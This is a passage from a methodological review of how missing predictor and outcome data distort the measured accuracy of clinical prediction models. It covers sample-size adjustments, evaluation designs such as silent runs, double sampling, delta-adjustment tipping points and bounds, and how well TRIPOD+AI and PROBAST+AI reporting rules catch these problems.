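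If researchers know too little about the likely missing data to run such a simulation, Martin and colleagues suggest multiplying the sample size by 1/(1 − π) as a rough adjustment. They define π as the share of incomplete patients in their simulation, but in their discussion they call it "the overall proportion of missing data", which readers could take for the missingness rate. With ten predictors, each missing independently in 5% of patients, the adjusted sample size is 897/0.60, or about 1,500 patients, if π is the share of incomplete patients, and 897/0.95, or about 945, if π is the missingness rate.

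The first reading is simple to interpret because it keeps the expected number of patients with complete data at 897. It is probably cautious for a study that uses imputation, since patients with incomplete data still contribute their recorded values. When 40% of patients have incomplete data, it requires 67% more patients, whereas 25% more was enough for discrimination.

In the intensive care example, missing data accounted for only part of the poor calibration. For a 21-weight model of death in hospital, the sample size formula gave 2,836 patients, and 22% of the data were missing. The median calibration slope was 0.85 with complete-case analysis and 0.88 or 0.89 with imputation, compared with 0.89 with no data missing. Even with no data missing, fewer than 45% of the development data sets gave a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. With twice as many patients, more than 70% did for every method except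 complete-case analysis. The lasso, a penalty that shrinks the weights, raised the average slope above 0.9 in the main simulation, but individual models remained about as unstable as without it.

### How uncertain the reported figure is

In a validation study, gaps widen the margin of error around the reported performance. The missingness rate is a poor measure of this effect too, because other variables may reveal much of what is missing. Madley-Dowd and colleagues recommend the fraction of missing information, the share of an estimate's variance that comes from differences between imputed data sets. In the notation of Rubin's rules, it is approximately

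(1 + 1/M) × B / total variance

They calculated it for a regression coefficient in their MCAR simulation. The second column below shows how much of the variation in the incomplete variable the imputation model could explain.

| Share missing | Variation explained | Fraction of missing information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.38 | 0.032 |
| 60% | 76% | 0.37 | 0.031 |
| 80% | 92% | 0.35 | 0.030 |

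The estimates are about equally precise even though the share of missing data doubles, because the imputation model has better information in the lower rows. But adding variables doesn't always help. In a study of 11,911 children in the Bristol area, 62% had no IQ score at age 15. Adding a measure of speech at age 9 to an imputation model that already used IQ at age 8 made the estimate less precise, probably because the speech measure was also missing for many children.

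The same calculation works for a performance measure. In the earlier example of five imputed data sets with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.72, differences between the data sets contributed 0.0003 of the total variance of 0.0007, a fraction of 0.43. Researchers would therefore need about 1/(1 − 0.43) = 1.75 times as many patients to get back to the standard error of 0.020 they would have with complete data. Five imputations are too few to estimate this fraction reliably, and Madley-Dowd and colleagues used 1,000.

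## Evaluation designs that reveal or hide the effects of missing data

Outside deletion experiments, whether a test reveals a problem with missing data depends on its design. Designs that reuse existing data cost less than those that collect new data.

### Random splits and complete-case test sets

A random split needs no extra data and reveals overfitting, but the training and test sets have the same kinds of missing data, and repeating the split doesn't change that. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, a study of acute kidney injury, reports a mean AUC of 0.956 with a standard deviation of 0.014 across 50 resamples of its data. The result therefore depends little on which patients land in the test set, but every sample came from the same records.

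For the external test, the researchers first included only patients with at most four missing predictors (3,850 of 40,960). They then allowed up to seven missing predictors (18,788 patients), and finally any number. The primary analysis, which used the strictest limit, gave the highest AUC, although the researchers describe the differences as small. If they had published only that analysis, readers would not have seen the two lower figures.

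Testing a model only on complete records doesn't always improve its reported performance. In *Interpretable machine learning model for predicting major adverse kidney events*, the external AUC was 0.840 in all patients and 0.835 in the 407 with complete data. In *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*, the AUC fell from 0.835 to 0.817 when the researchers used only complete records. They note that selection, a smaller sample and a different mix of patients could each explain the drop.

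Comparing the complete-case result with the result for everyone is useful because a difference shows that selecting complete cases affects measured performance. Even if the two AUCs agree, sensitivity may still be wrong, as in the example where the laboratory's software withheld low lactate results.

### Results by observation pattern

Researchers can also group the test patients by which predictors were recorded, and report each group's size, number of outcomes, average predicted risk and model accuracy. For example, when the software fills in the average lactate value for the half of patients whose sample was lost, the overall sensitivity of 0.32 combines a sensitivity of 0.63 among patients with a result and zero among those without one.

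The AUC needs more care because the overall AUC is not an average of the groups' AUCs. In the brain injury example, the pattern-aware model has an AUC of 0.80 overall, but only 0.63 among patients who can say which drugs they take. Among those who can't, it is 0.50 because the model gives them all the same predicted risk. Most of the model's accuracy comes from telling the two groups apart, and you can't see this from the overall AUC alone.

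The simplest check for informative missingness is to compare event rates between patients with and without a recorded value. *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* reports these rates for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, in heart patients from two Chinese cities. In Dali, 12.3% of patients with an HbA1c result developed kidney injury, compared with 10.0% of those without. In Baoshan, the rates were 20.9% and 14.7%.

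*Machine learning models for predicting hepatocellular carcinoma development*, a study of liver cancer in people with hepatitis B, reports results by the number of missing predictors. In the external data, one model had a sensitivity of 0.83 when nothing was missing, 0.72 with at most one predictor missing and 0.63 with up to four. Each group includes the ones before it, so these figures understate the difference between complete and very incomplete records. They are also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for complete records runs from 0.54 to 1.00. Patients with complete records may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the missing values may not explain the whole drop.

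Small groups are the main drawback of this design. When many predictors are incomplete, researchers can report performance separately for the common missingness patterns and combine the rare ones.

### Several handling methods side by side

Repeating the same test with several ways of filling in missing values takes only computing time. In the antibiotic resistance study, four laboratory predictors were missing for more than a quarter of the development patients. The AUC was 0.834 or 0.835 with single imputation and with medians, 0.839 with multiple imputation, and 0.841 when the researchers averaged each patient's predictions across imputations. These differences are far smaller than the width of the confidence interval for multiple imputation, which ran from 0.78 to 0.89.

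This is good evidence that the choice among these methods hardly affected the ranking of patients. It provides little evidence about calibration, where Tsvetanova and colleagues found much of the harm from mismatched methods. The methods can also agree on a wrong answer, because they all estimate missing values from recorded ones. In the example of the clerk who deletes lactate results that look like mistakes, complete-case analysis, weighting and multiple imputation all give an AUC of 0.82, but the true value is 0.70.

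The comparison is most informative when researchers say which figure estimates ideal performance and which estimates pragmatic performance. A large difference between them then shows how much missing data reduces performance, and does not justify choosing the higher figure.

### Another hospital or a later period

Testing a model at another site can reveal missingness shift, but many other things also change. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* pooled 82 comparisons and found that the AUC at new hospitals was on average 0.037 lower than in internal validation. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140.

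Researchers can narrow down the cause of a drop in performance by comparing missingness rates between sites and by retesting the model without the affected predictors. In the study of heart patients, HbA1c was missing for 44.3% of patients in Dali, where the researchers developed the model, and for 82.6% in Baoshan. In Baoshan, the full eight-predictor model had an AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.832 for a model with only four routine predictors. A model without HbA1c scored 0.821, only 0.002 higher than the full model, so most of the gap must have a cause other than missing HbA1c results.

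Evaluating a model on data from a later period can hide the effects of missing data, because researchers usually extract the data long after the event, when staff have had time to complete the records.

### A silent run on live data

In a silent run, also called a silent trial, the model makes predictions for current patients from live data, but clinicians don't see the predictions. Because the data are live, the model uses only what is on file when it makes each prediction.

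In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) describe two models that predict which patients will need intensive care after planned surgery at three London hospital sites. The smaller model used 31 routine predictors. The larger one used 38, including information from booking forms and the assessment before surgery. They tested both models on stored records from May to December 2023, then ran them silently for three weeks in 2024.

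The bed errors in the table are root mean square errors in the predicted number of intensive care beds needed each day.

| Measure, one day before surgery | Stored records, smaller model | Stored records, larger model | Live data, smaller model | Live data, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Bed error, site A | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.37 |
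| Bed error, site B | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
| Bed error, site C | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The larger model performed slightly better than the smaller one on stored records but worse on live data. Its extra predictors were 85–95% complete in the stored records but only 45–55% complete in the live data, apparently because staff entered much of the information later. Testing on stored records from a later period than the training data had not revealed the problem, because both models performed steadily through all eight months.

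The drop in completeness is much more certain than the ranking of the two models. The reversal is based on few patients, since only 81 of the 710 in the silent run went to intensive care, and the researchers could not calculate confidence intervals for the bed errors. The share admitted to intensive care was also lower than before (11.4% against 16.5%).

Performance doesn't always fall in a silent run. In *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, a model predicting deaths in hospital had an AUC of 0.86 on live data, compared with 0.87 in the original test. When performance does fall, missing data may not be the cause. *The silent trial* describes a model for blocked kidneys in infants whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the children's ages, which kidney was affected and the image format. After corrections, the AUC was 0.85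 to 0.91. Because a silent run measures only the total loss in performance, researchers have to find the cause separately, by comparing the completeness of each predictor between the original and live data, among other things.

The design requires a connection to the hospital's live systems and enough time for outcomes to occur. It can't show how doctors' ordering habits will change once they see the predictions. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found huge variation in how such evaluations are done and a lack of clear guidelines. If the database stores the time of each entry, evaluators can approximate the design more easily by rebuilding each record as it stood when the model would have run.

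### Measuring a sample of the missing values

Unlike the designs so far, measuring some of the missing values can distinguish MAR from MNAR. Suppose the hospital in the clerk example has stored blood from the 125 patients without a lactate result, of whom 35 died and 90 survived. Researchers test a random 20 from each group and find that all 20 patients who died had low lactate and all 20 survivors had high lactate. Multiple imputation had assigned high lactate to 77% of the patients who died and 13% of the survivors, so 40 tests are enough to show that the AUC of 0.82 is badly wrong. Extending each sample's result to its whole group gives the true AUC, 0.70.

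Statisticians call this double sampling. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) sets out when it works. Researchers must choose the sample at random, or with probabilities that depend only on recorded data, and they can't systematically leave out any type of patient with missing data. If they can't reach some of the chosen patients, the recorded data must be enough to predict which ones. The paper also advises collecting the data differently the second time, such as by telephone or detailed chart review, because people who ignored one questionnaire may ignore another for the same reason. For a predictor like lactate, the new value must also describe the patient at the original time, so researchers can test stored blood but not a fresh sample.

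The same approach works for missing outcomes. *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a school screening programme for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, that combines manual examination with AI analysis of 3D scans. Of 5,026 students, 185 screened positive, and X-rays confirmed scoliosis in 160. The researchers also X-rayed a random 300 of the 4,841 students who screened negative and found two more cases.

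Sensitivity is 160/162 = 0.988 among confirmed cases. But the two missed cases represent about 2 × 4,841/300 = 32 students, which lowers the estimate to 160/192 = 0.832. This corrected estimate is imprecise because it depends on only two children. The exact 95% confidence interval for two cases in 300 corresponds to 4 to 116 missed cases, or a sensitivity between 0.58 and 0.98.

In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of rheumatic heart disease in children, researchers similarly gave the reference test to every child who screened positive and to a random sample of the others. They used multiple imputation instead of weighting to account for the children who did not receive the test.

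### Delta adjustment and tipping points

Researchers who can't recover the missing values can still find out how wrong the MAR assumption would have to be to change their conclusion. They usually do this with delta adjustment, which Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain for regression coefficients in *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation*. The method also applies to performance measures.

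1. Impute the missing values under MAR, with the outcome in the imputation model.
2. Shift the imputed values by a chosen amount, delta (δ). For a continuous predictor, add δ to each imputed value. For a yes-or-no predictor, add δ to the log odds of "yes" before drawing the values.
3. Recalculate the AUC and calibration in each completed data set and pool the results.
4. Repeat for a range of δ. With δ = 0, the result should match the original analysis.
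5. Find the tipping point, the δ at which the conclusion changes.
6. Judge whether a δ of that size is plausible.

The analysis is for estimates of ideal performance, since estimates of pragmatic performance don't require the filled-in values to be correct.

In the clerk example, suppose the hospital will adopt the model only if its AUC is at least 0.75. The table shows the effect of different shifts in the log odds of high lactate among patients without a result. The model predicts a 40% risk of death for patients with high lactate and 10% for those with low lactate.

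| δ for patients who died | δ for survivors | AUC | Deaths, high lactate | Deaths, low lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 59% | 6% |
| −2 | −2 | 0.79 | 59% | 8% |
| +2 | +2 | 0.82 | 53% | 5% |
| −2 | +2 | 0.76 | 49% | 8% |
| −2.34 | +2.34 | 0.75 | 47% | 8% |
| −4 | +4 | 0.72 | 42% | 10% |

When δ is the same for every patient, the AUC never drops below 0.76, however large the shift. A researcher who tried only a shared δ would call the result robust, even though the true AUC is 0.70. The tipping point appears only when δ differs between patients who died and survivors, because the clerk's deletions depended on lactate and outcome together. At δ = ±2.34, the odds of high lactate are about ten times lower among patients who died, and ten times higher among survivors, than MAR implies.

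Whether that is plausible depends on why the values are missing. A factor of ten would be hard to believe if sample tubes had broken in transit, but not if someone had been removing results that looked wrong.

One way to defend a range for δ is to ask people who know the patients. Nguyen and colleagues used a study of 4,882 Australian children that related mothers' mental illness to the children's later behaviour scores. Three experts had estimated, in separate interviews, how families with missing answers differed from the others, and the researchers combined these estimates into a distribution for each δ. Under MAR, the difference in behaviour scores was 0.65 points. With δ for the mothers' illness held at its median, the difference was between 0.69 and 0.83 points as δ for the behaviour score moved from its 25th to its 75th percentile. The conclusion held because this change is small on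 a 40-point scale.

Experts find it easiest to compare everyone who has missing data with everyone who doesn't. But δ compares people with and without missing data who are alike on every other variable in the imputation model, including the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues therefore convert the experts' answers before using them.

*Population-calibrated multiple imputation for a binary/categorical covariate in categorical regression models* (2018) proposes using outside data to choose δ, so that the completed data match a known population figure. If a survey shows that 30% of emergency patients have high lactate, a single δ of about 2.4 reproduces that share in the clerk example, but the AUC is still 0.82. The paper notes that one shift may not be enough if missingness also alters the relation between predictor and outcome, as in this example. A remeasured sample is better evidence because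 it gives δ separately for each outcome group.

Tipping-point analyses are appealing because, as *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* explains, they replace a question about the missingness mechanism, which can't be answered from the data, with one about how wrong MAR would have to be to change the conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they also encourage all-or-nothing conclusions. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026), for example, shifting the log odds for missing readings from −2 to 2 changed the sign of the estimated difference in one model. But the estimate moved only from −0.24 to +0.12 percentage points, which would hardly matter to anyone using the system.

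### Bounds for missing outcomes

Bounds go further and allow the missing values to be anything. Suppose a study follows 1,000 patients and the outcomes of 900 are known. Of these, 90 had the event, and the model had flagged 72 of those 90, a sensitivity of 80%. The model also flagged 20 of the 100 patients with unknown outcomes.

In the worst case, the model is wrong about all 100 patients. None of the 20 flagged patients had the event and all 80 unflagged patients did, so sensitivity is 72/(90 + 80) = 72/170 = 42%. In the best case, the model is right about all 100, and sensitivity is (72 + 20)/(90 + 20) = 92/110 = 84%.

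Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, calculated such bounds for several performance measures with 10% to 30% of outcomes missing, and judged them too loose to be useful. A range from 42% to 84% is too wide to justify adopting a model. But the worst case requires an event rate of 80% among patients with unknown outcomes, compared with 10% among the rest, which few people would defend. Researchers can state what they are willing to assume and recalculate the bounds.

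Suppose the model flagged 180 of the 900 patients with known outcomes. The event rate is then 72/180 = 40% among flagged patients and 18/720 = 2.5% among the others.

| Assumption about the 100 patients | Lowest sensitivity | Highest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 84% |
| At most 20 had the event | 65% | 84% |
| At most 10 had the event | 72% | 82% |
| 70 of them, 14 flagged, have the same event rates as patients with known outcomes | 64% | 81% |
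| Event rates are within a factor of 4 of the known rates | 74% | 83% |
| Event rates are within a factor of 2 of the known rates | 78% | 82% |
| Event rates equal the known rates (MAR) | 80% | 80% |

The factors of 4 and 2 apply separately to flagged and unflagged patients. These ranges exclude sampling error, which, with 90 events, adds about 8 percentage points in either direction.

The row with 70 patients is based on the reasons outcomes are missing. A clinic's closure might explain 70 missing outcomes, and researchers could reasonably treat those as MAR while assuming nothing about the other 30. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this approach to a study of HIV in Malawi. Treating even one reason for missing data as random narrowed the bounds meaningfully, and treating three that way narrowed them substantially.

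Bounds can also give a tipping point. If the hospital requires a sensitivity of 75% and the flagged patients have the expected 8 events, the model fails only if at least 9 of the 80 unflagged patients (11%) had the event, which is more than four times the known rate of 2.5%. The hospital can then judge whether patients lost to follow-up could plausibly be that much sicker.

The AUC has similar bounds. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) calculates them for COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The bounds are needed because some people reoffend without being caught. The observed AUC was about 0.69. With hidden reoffending set at 5%, the true AUC for white defendants could lie between 0.63 and 0.76, and at 12% between 0.51 and 0.84. According to the paper, assumptions about the hidden reoffenders' likely scores would narrow both ranges.

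Dervovic and Cashmore prefer to draw each missing outcome at random, using a calibrated probability for each case. This gives a distribution of plausible values instead of two extremes. In tests on six data sets with 30% of outcomes missing at random, the average error in the share of correct classifications was 0.008, compared with 0.012 when they ignored cases without an outcome. But when missingness depended on the outcome, ignoring those cases gave better estimates of sensitivity. The probabilities came from cases with known outcomes and were wrong for the others, a possibility that bounds allow for.

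### The designs compared

"Yes" in the table means that a design can reveal the problem, and "No" means that the problem can be present without noticeably affecting the result.

| Design | Selective exclusion | Mismatched imputation | Informative missingness | Missingness shift | Missing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | No | No | No | No | No |
| Complete-case test set | Only by comparison with all patients | No | No | No | No |
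| Results by observation pattern | Yes | Yes, if the test uses the hospital's rule for gaps | Yes | Only if repeated at another site or time | No |
| Several handling methods side by side | Yes, if one of them is complete-case analysis | Yes, if one of them is the hospital's rule | Only by comparing models with and without indicators | No | Only if the methods also differ for outcomes |
| Another site or later period | No | Only if the test uses the local rule for gaps | Only with results by pattern | Yes, mixed with other changes | No |
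| Silent run on live data | Yes, if the software scores everyone | Yes | Only with results by pattern | Yes, up to the time of the run | No |
| Measuring a sample of missing values | Yes | Shows errors in the filled-in values | Shows whether the missing values explain it | Only if repeated | Yes, if the sample covers outcomes |
| Delta adjustment | Shows how large the error could be | No | No | No | Shows how large the error could be |
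| Bounds | Gives the largest possible error | No | No | No | Gives the largest possible error |

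## What published studies and reporting rules do about missing data

Readers can interpret an accuracy figure only if the paper states what data were missing and how the researchers handled them. For more than twenty years, reviewers have counted how often papers do this. Reporting has improved somewhat, but the evidence that researchers now handle missing data better is weak.

### What the reviews found

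*Missing covariate data within cancer prognostic studies* (Burton and Altman, 2004) reviewed 100 articles published in 2002. Predictor values were missing in 81 of them, and only 32 of those 81 gave enough information to tell how the researchers had handled the missing values.

*External validation of multivariable prediction models* (Collins, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 78 validation studies published in 2010. Of these, 42 (54%) did not mention missing data and 50 (64%) analysed only complete cases. The two groups overlap because the reviewers counted a study as complete-case if nothing in it suggested otherwise. Only eight studies gave the number of missing values for each predictor. One study had no data on one predictor and set it to zero for every patient.

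Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate TRIPOD, a reporting checklist for prediction studies that appeared in 2015. More recent reviews cover a wide range of models:

- Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020), in *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, reviewed scores that hospital staff calculate from pulse, breathing and other vital signs.
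- Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, covered 62 studies published in 2019.
- Jian, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk prediction models for pregnancy outcomes in recurrent pregnancy loss*, covered 15 studies published from 2020 to 2024.
- *Risk prediction models for sarcopenia in elderly people* (2025) deals with age-related muscle loss.
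- *Systematic review of prognostic models in Parkinson’s disease* (2025) covers 25 studies.
- *Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy* (2026) covers 12 studies of spinal cord compression in the neck.

The percentages in the table refer to all the studies in each review, or all the models in the sarcopenia review.

| Review | Sample | Method not stated | Complete cases | Multiple imputation |
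|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues, 2014 | 78 validation studies | 54% | 64% | 9% |
| Gerry and colleagues, 2020 | 84 validation studies | 33% | 43% | 1% |
| Dhiman and colleagues, 2022 | 62 studies | Not given | 48% | 8% |
| Jian and colleagues, 2025 | 15 studies | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| *Risk prediction models for sarcopenia in elderly people*, 2025 | 70 models | 41% | 43% | 7% |
| *Systematic review of prognostic models in Parkinson’s disease*, 2025 | 25 studies | Not given | 28% | 8% |
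| *Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy*, 2026 | 12 studies | 17% | 42% | 8% |

Much of the apparent drop in complete-case analysis since 2014 comes from a change in how studies are counted. If studies that didn't state a method also count as complete-case, the share is 76% for early warning scores, 67% for pregnancy loss, 84% for sarcopenia and 58% for the spinal cord models. That assumption is reasonable because statistical software drops incomplete records by default, as Jian and colleagues note. These shares show no clear improvement on the 2014 figure of 64%, although the reviews cover fields too different to establish a trend.

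Ren, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Missing Data*, reviewed 51 studies that developed models of cardiovascular risk in people with type 2 diabetes. Up to 2015, 9 of 15 studies reported missing values, compared with 31 of 36 afterwards. The number using multiple imputation rose from 2 to at least 10. Among the studies that reported missing values, deletion did not become rarer (3 of 9 used it before, 13 of 31 after). The reviewers suggest that the TRIPOD reporting checklist may have helped. But with only 15 older studies, the rise in reporting could be due to chance, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes.

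*Methodological Quality of Prognostic Models for Periodontitis*, a 2026 review of models for gum disease, found that five recent models used explicit methods to handle missing predictors, whereas older studies tended to exclude patients with incomplete records.

Studies still rarely discuss why values are missing. None of the 62 oncology studies stated an assumed missingness mechanism, and only four of the 51 diabetes studies did, two assuming MAR and two MNAR. *Detection of rare medical events in electronic health records using machine learning*, a 2026 review, calls identifying the mechanism "indispensable" for choosing a method. The observed data can't distinguish MAR from MNAR, so studies can't meet that standard. A description of who orders the test, and when, would be more useful to readers than an unsupported claim that the data are MAR or MNAR.

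Some recent studies use methods that earlier examples showed to be risky. One of the spinal cord studies, published in 2025, recorded every missing yes-or-no value as "no", which makes a missing value indistinguishable from a real "no". Another removed every predictor with more than 5% of its values missing.

### Models that clinicians already use

Poor reporting matters more because it affects models in wide use. UK hospitals have to use early warning scores, and staff calculate them hundreds of millions of times a year. Gerry and colleagues found only one validation study of these scores that used multiple imputation. They rated all 95 studies in their review at high risk of bias, for several reasons besides missing data.

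*Missing data was handled inconsistently in UK prediction models* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 models recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service. About half of the development articles (52%) and validation articles (48%) did not report how the researchers had handled missing data. In clinical use, 57% of the models required a value for every predictor and 43% accepted missing values.

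Only three of the 23 models handled missing data consistently from development through to use. For the other 20, the published accuracy may not apply to the procedure clinicians follow. For example, the QRISK calculator replaces missing values with averages, although its validation used multiple imputation.

### Exclusion through eligibility criteria

Researchers can also remove incomplete records before the analysis begins, by requiring complete data for entry to the study. Of the 30 complete-case studies that Dhiman and colleagues found, 26 did this. *Developing risk prediction models for type 2 diabetes*, a 2011 review of 39 studies, reported that 21 excluded people with missing values, often through a stated inclusion criterion.

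In version (d) of the lactate example, a clerk deleted results that looked like mistakes. A paper could state, "We included 875 emergency patients with a recorded lactate," and truthfully report no missing values and an AUC of 0.82. Its results would not show that there had been 1,000 patients, or that the AUC among all of them was 0.70. The paper would have no section on missing data, which a reader might take as a sign of good data.

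Only 12 of the 62 oncology studies reported how many people they had excluded in this way. The median was 11.1% (range 0.5% to 57.8%), close to the 12.5% that the clerk removed. An exclusion of typical size can therefore seriously distort reported performance if it depends on both the predictors and the outcome. Whether this happened in these studies is unknown.

*Prediction of pulmonary infection during chemotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, a 2026 study, shows better practice. Its researchers excluded patients with missing data under pre-specified criteria, but they reported how many they excluded (12) and repeated the analysis with 20 imputed data sets. They also found no significant differences in age, sex or major illnesses between included and excluded patients, and concluded that values were probably missing at random. This second check was weaker, because a comparison with 12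 excluded patients can detect only very large differences, and even a perfect match would not establish that values were missing at random.

A data requirement is fair if the hospital will also apply it when using the model, so a clinician must be able to check it at the moment of prediction. A clinician can check whether a patient is over 18 or has a lactate result, but not whether the patient will complete follow-up. Six of the oncology studies excluded patients lost to follow-up, and 12 of the 25 Parkinson's studies did not report how many patients were lost to follow-up.

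### What TRIPOD+AI requires authors to report

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, replaced the 2015 checklist with 27 items that apply to both regression and machine learning. Authors use it to describe what they did; it does not prescribe methods. Several items concern missing data:

- Items 6b and 20a cover the eligibility criteria and the flow of participants through the study.
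- Under item 11, authors describe how they handled missing data and give reasons for omitting any.
- Item 20b includes the amount of missing data in each data source or setting.
- Item 26 covers limitations, including the effect of missing data on bias and generalisability.
- Under item 27a, authors describe how users should handle poor-quality or unavailable inputs when they implement the model.

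The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) is more specific about item 11. Authors should report the number of missing values for each predictor, any assumptions about why values are missing, and any patients or predictors they left out because of missing data. If they imputed values, they should describe the method in full and confirm that they imputed the training and test data separately.

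### What PROBAST+AI asks assessors to judge

PROBAST+AI is for people who assess a study after its completion, such as systematic reviewers, journal editors and hospitals choosing a model. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, set out 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The evaluation questions most relevant to missing data are:

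- 1.3: Did the inclusions and exclusions produce a representative data set?
- 2.4: Were the predictors available at the time the model was intended to be used?
- 4.3: Did the analysis handle participants with missing or censored data appropriately?
- 4.5 and 4.6: Did the researchers avoid leakage between training and test data, and repeat every development step when resampling?

Assessors answer on a scale from "yes" to "no", with "no information" as another option, and then rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. A single "no" does not automatically make the rating high.

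Question 1.3 is well suited to detecting exclusion through eligibility criteria. The 2019 version of PROBAST also had a question about whether the analysis included all enrolled participants, but the correct answer can be yes even for a study that enrols only people with complete data. PROBAST+AI no longer has that question.

Moons and colleagues, who developed the tool, also propose that regulators' clinical reviewers use it when a company submits prediction software for approval as a medical device. They name the US Food and Drug Administration among the potential users. They describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as "largely unregulated and non-standardised", and their proposal does not oblige manufacturers to report missing data in any particular way.

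### Which problems the rules would catch

The table assumes that authors report everything TRIPOD+AI requires and that assessors apply PROBAST+AI carefully.

| Problem | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selective exclusion of incomplete records | Readers could see it | Yes, under 1.3 and 4.3 |
| Imputation before splitting the data | Yes, under item 11 | Yes, under 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Test outcomes used to estimate pragmatic performance | Only if the imputation details list the outcome | Only if the assessor considers the intended use |
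| Validation that handles gaps differently from the hospital | Only in development studies, under 27a | No direct question |
| Accuracy that comes from doctors' test orders | No | Partly, under 2.4 |
| Missingness shift | Partly, by comparing amounts under 20b | Partly, through the rating of applicability |
| Missing outcomes | Partly, under 11 and 20a | Yes, under 4.3 |

The reporting rules are strongest on exclusion and leakage and weakest on the mismatch between validation and use, which the 2021 review of UK models suggests is very common.

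Item 27a is the only TRIPOD+AI item that directly addresses missing inputs when a model is in use, but it applies only to studies that develop a model. Researchers who validate an existing model at a new hospital can follow the whole checklist without stating what the hospital's software does when a value is missing. Item 12g requires them to describe how they calculated the predictions, but the expanded checklist's guidance on that item covers formulas and code, not missing inputs. Extending item 27a to validation studies would close most of this gap.

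The word "appropriately" in question 4.3 of PROBAST+AI is hard to apply because the right method depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Gerry and colleagues recommend multiple imputation as best practice, and an assessor who agreed might mark down a validation that replaced missing values with averages, even if the hospital's software does the same. Assessors already have to specify the model's intended use before they start, so they could record the hospital's rule for missing values then and judge question 4.3 against it.

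Question 2.4 has a similar limitation, because predictors are often only partly available. An assessor could reasonably answer "yes" for the extra predictors in the London study of intensive care beds, because staff collect them, but overlook that about half the values arrive too late.

Neither set of rules can help much if papers leave out the necessary details. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review published in January 2026, kept the original PROBAST as its main tool, partly because many of the studies predated the new version and reported so little that a full assessment would mostly have recorded missing information. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a scoring system that should make it easier to measure whether reporting improves. But a high score would show only that a paper's reporting is complete. Researchers who dropped half of their patients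 for a bad reason would still satisfy item 11 if they reported this fully.

### What a reader needs from a paper

To interpret an accuracy figure, a reader needs to know:

- how many patients met the clinical entry criteria before anyone removed incomplete records, and how many of those removed had the outcome
- how many values were missing for each predictor, and how many patients had at least one missing
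- why they were missing, including who decides to order the test and when the result reaches the record
- how the researchers filled the gaps, and whether they used the test patients' outcomes
- what the software will do about a missing value in use, and how well the model performs under that rule, including its calibration
- how many outcomes were unknown, and who received the reference test

This need not take much space. For the earlier example of a hospital that loses half of its lactate samples, most of it fits in a few sentences:

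"All 1,000 eligible patients had a known outcome, and 190 died. The laboratory accidentally lost the lactate samples of 500 patients, 95 of whom died. When we replaced the missing results with the average, as the hospital's software does, sensitivity was 0.32, specificity was 0.89, and the model predicted 175 deaths. Using multiple imputation that included the outcome, we estimated that sensitivity would be 0.63 and specificity 0.78 if every patient had a result."
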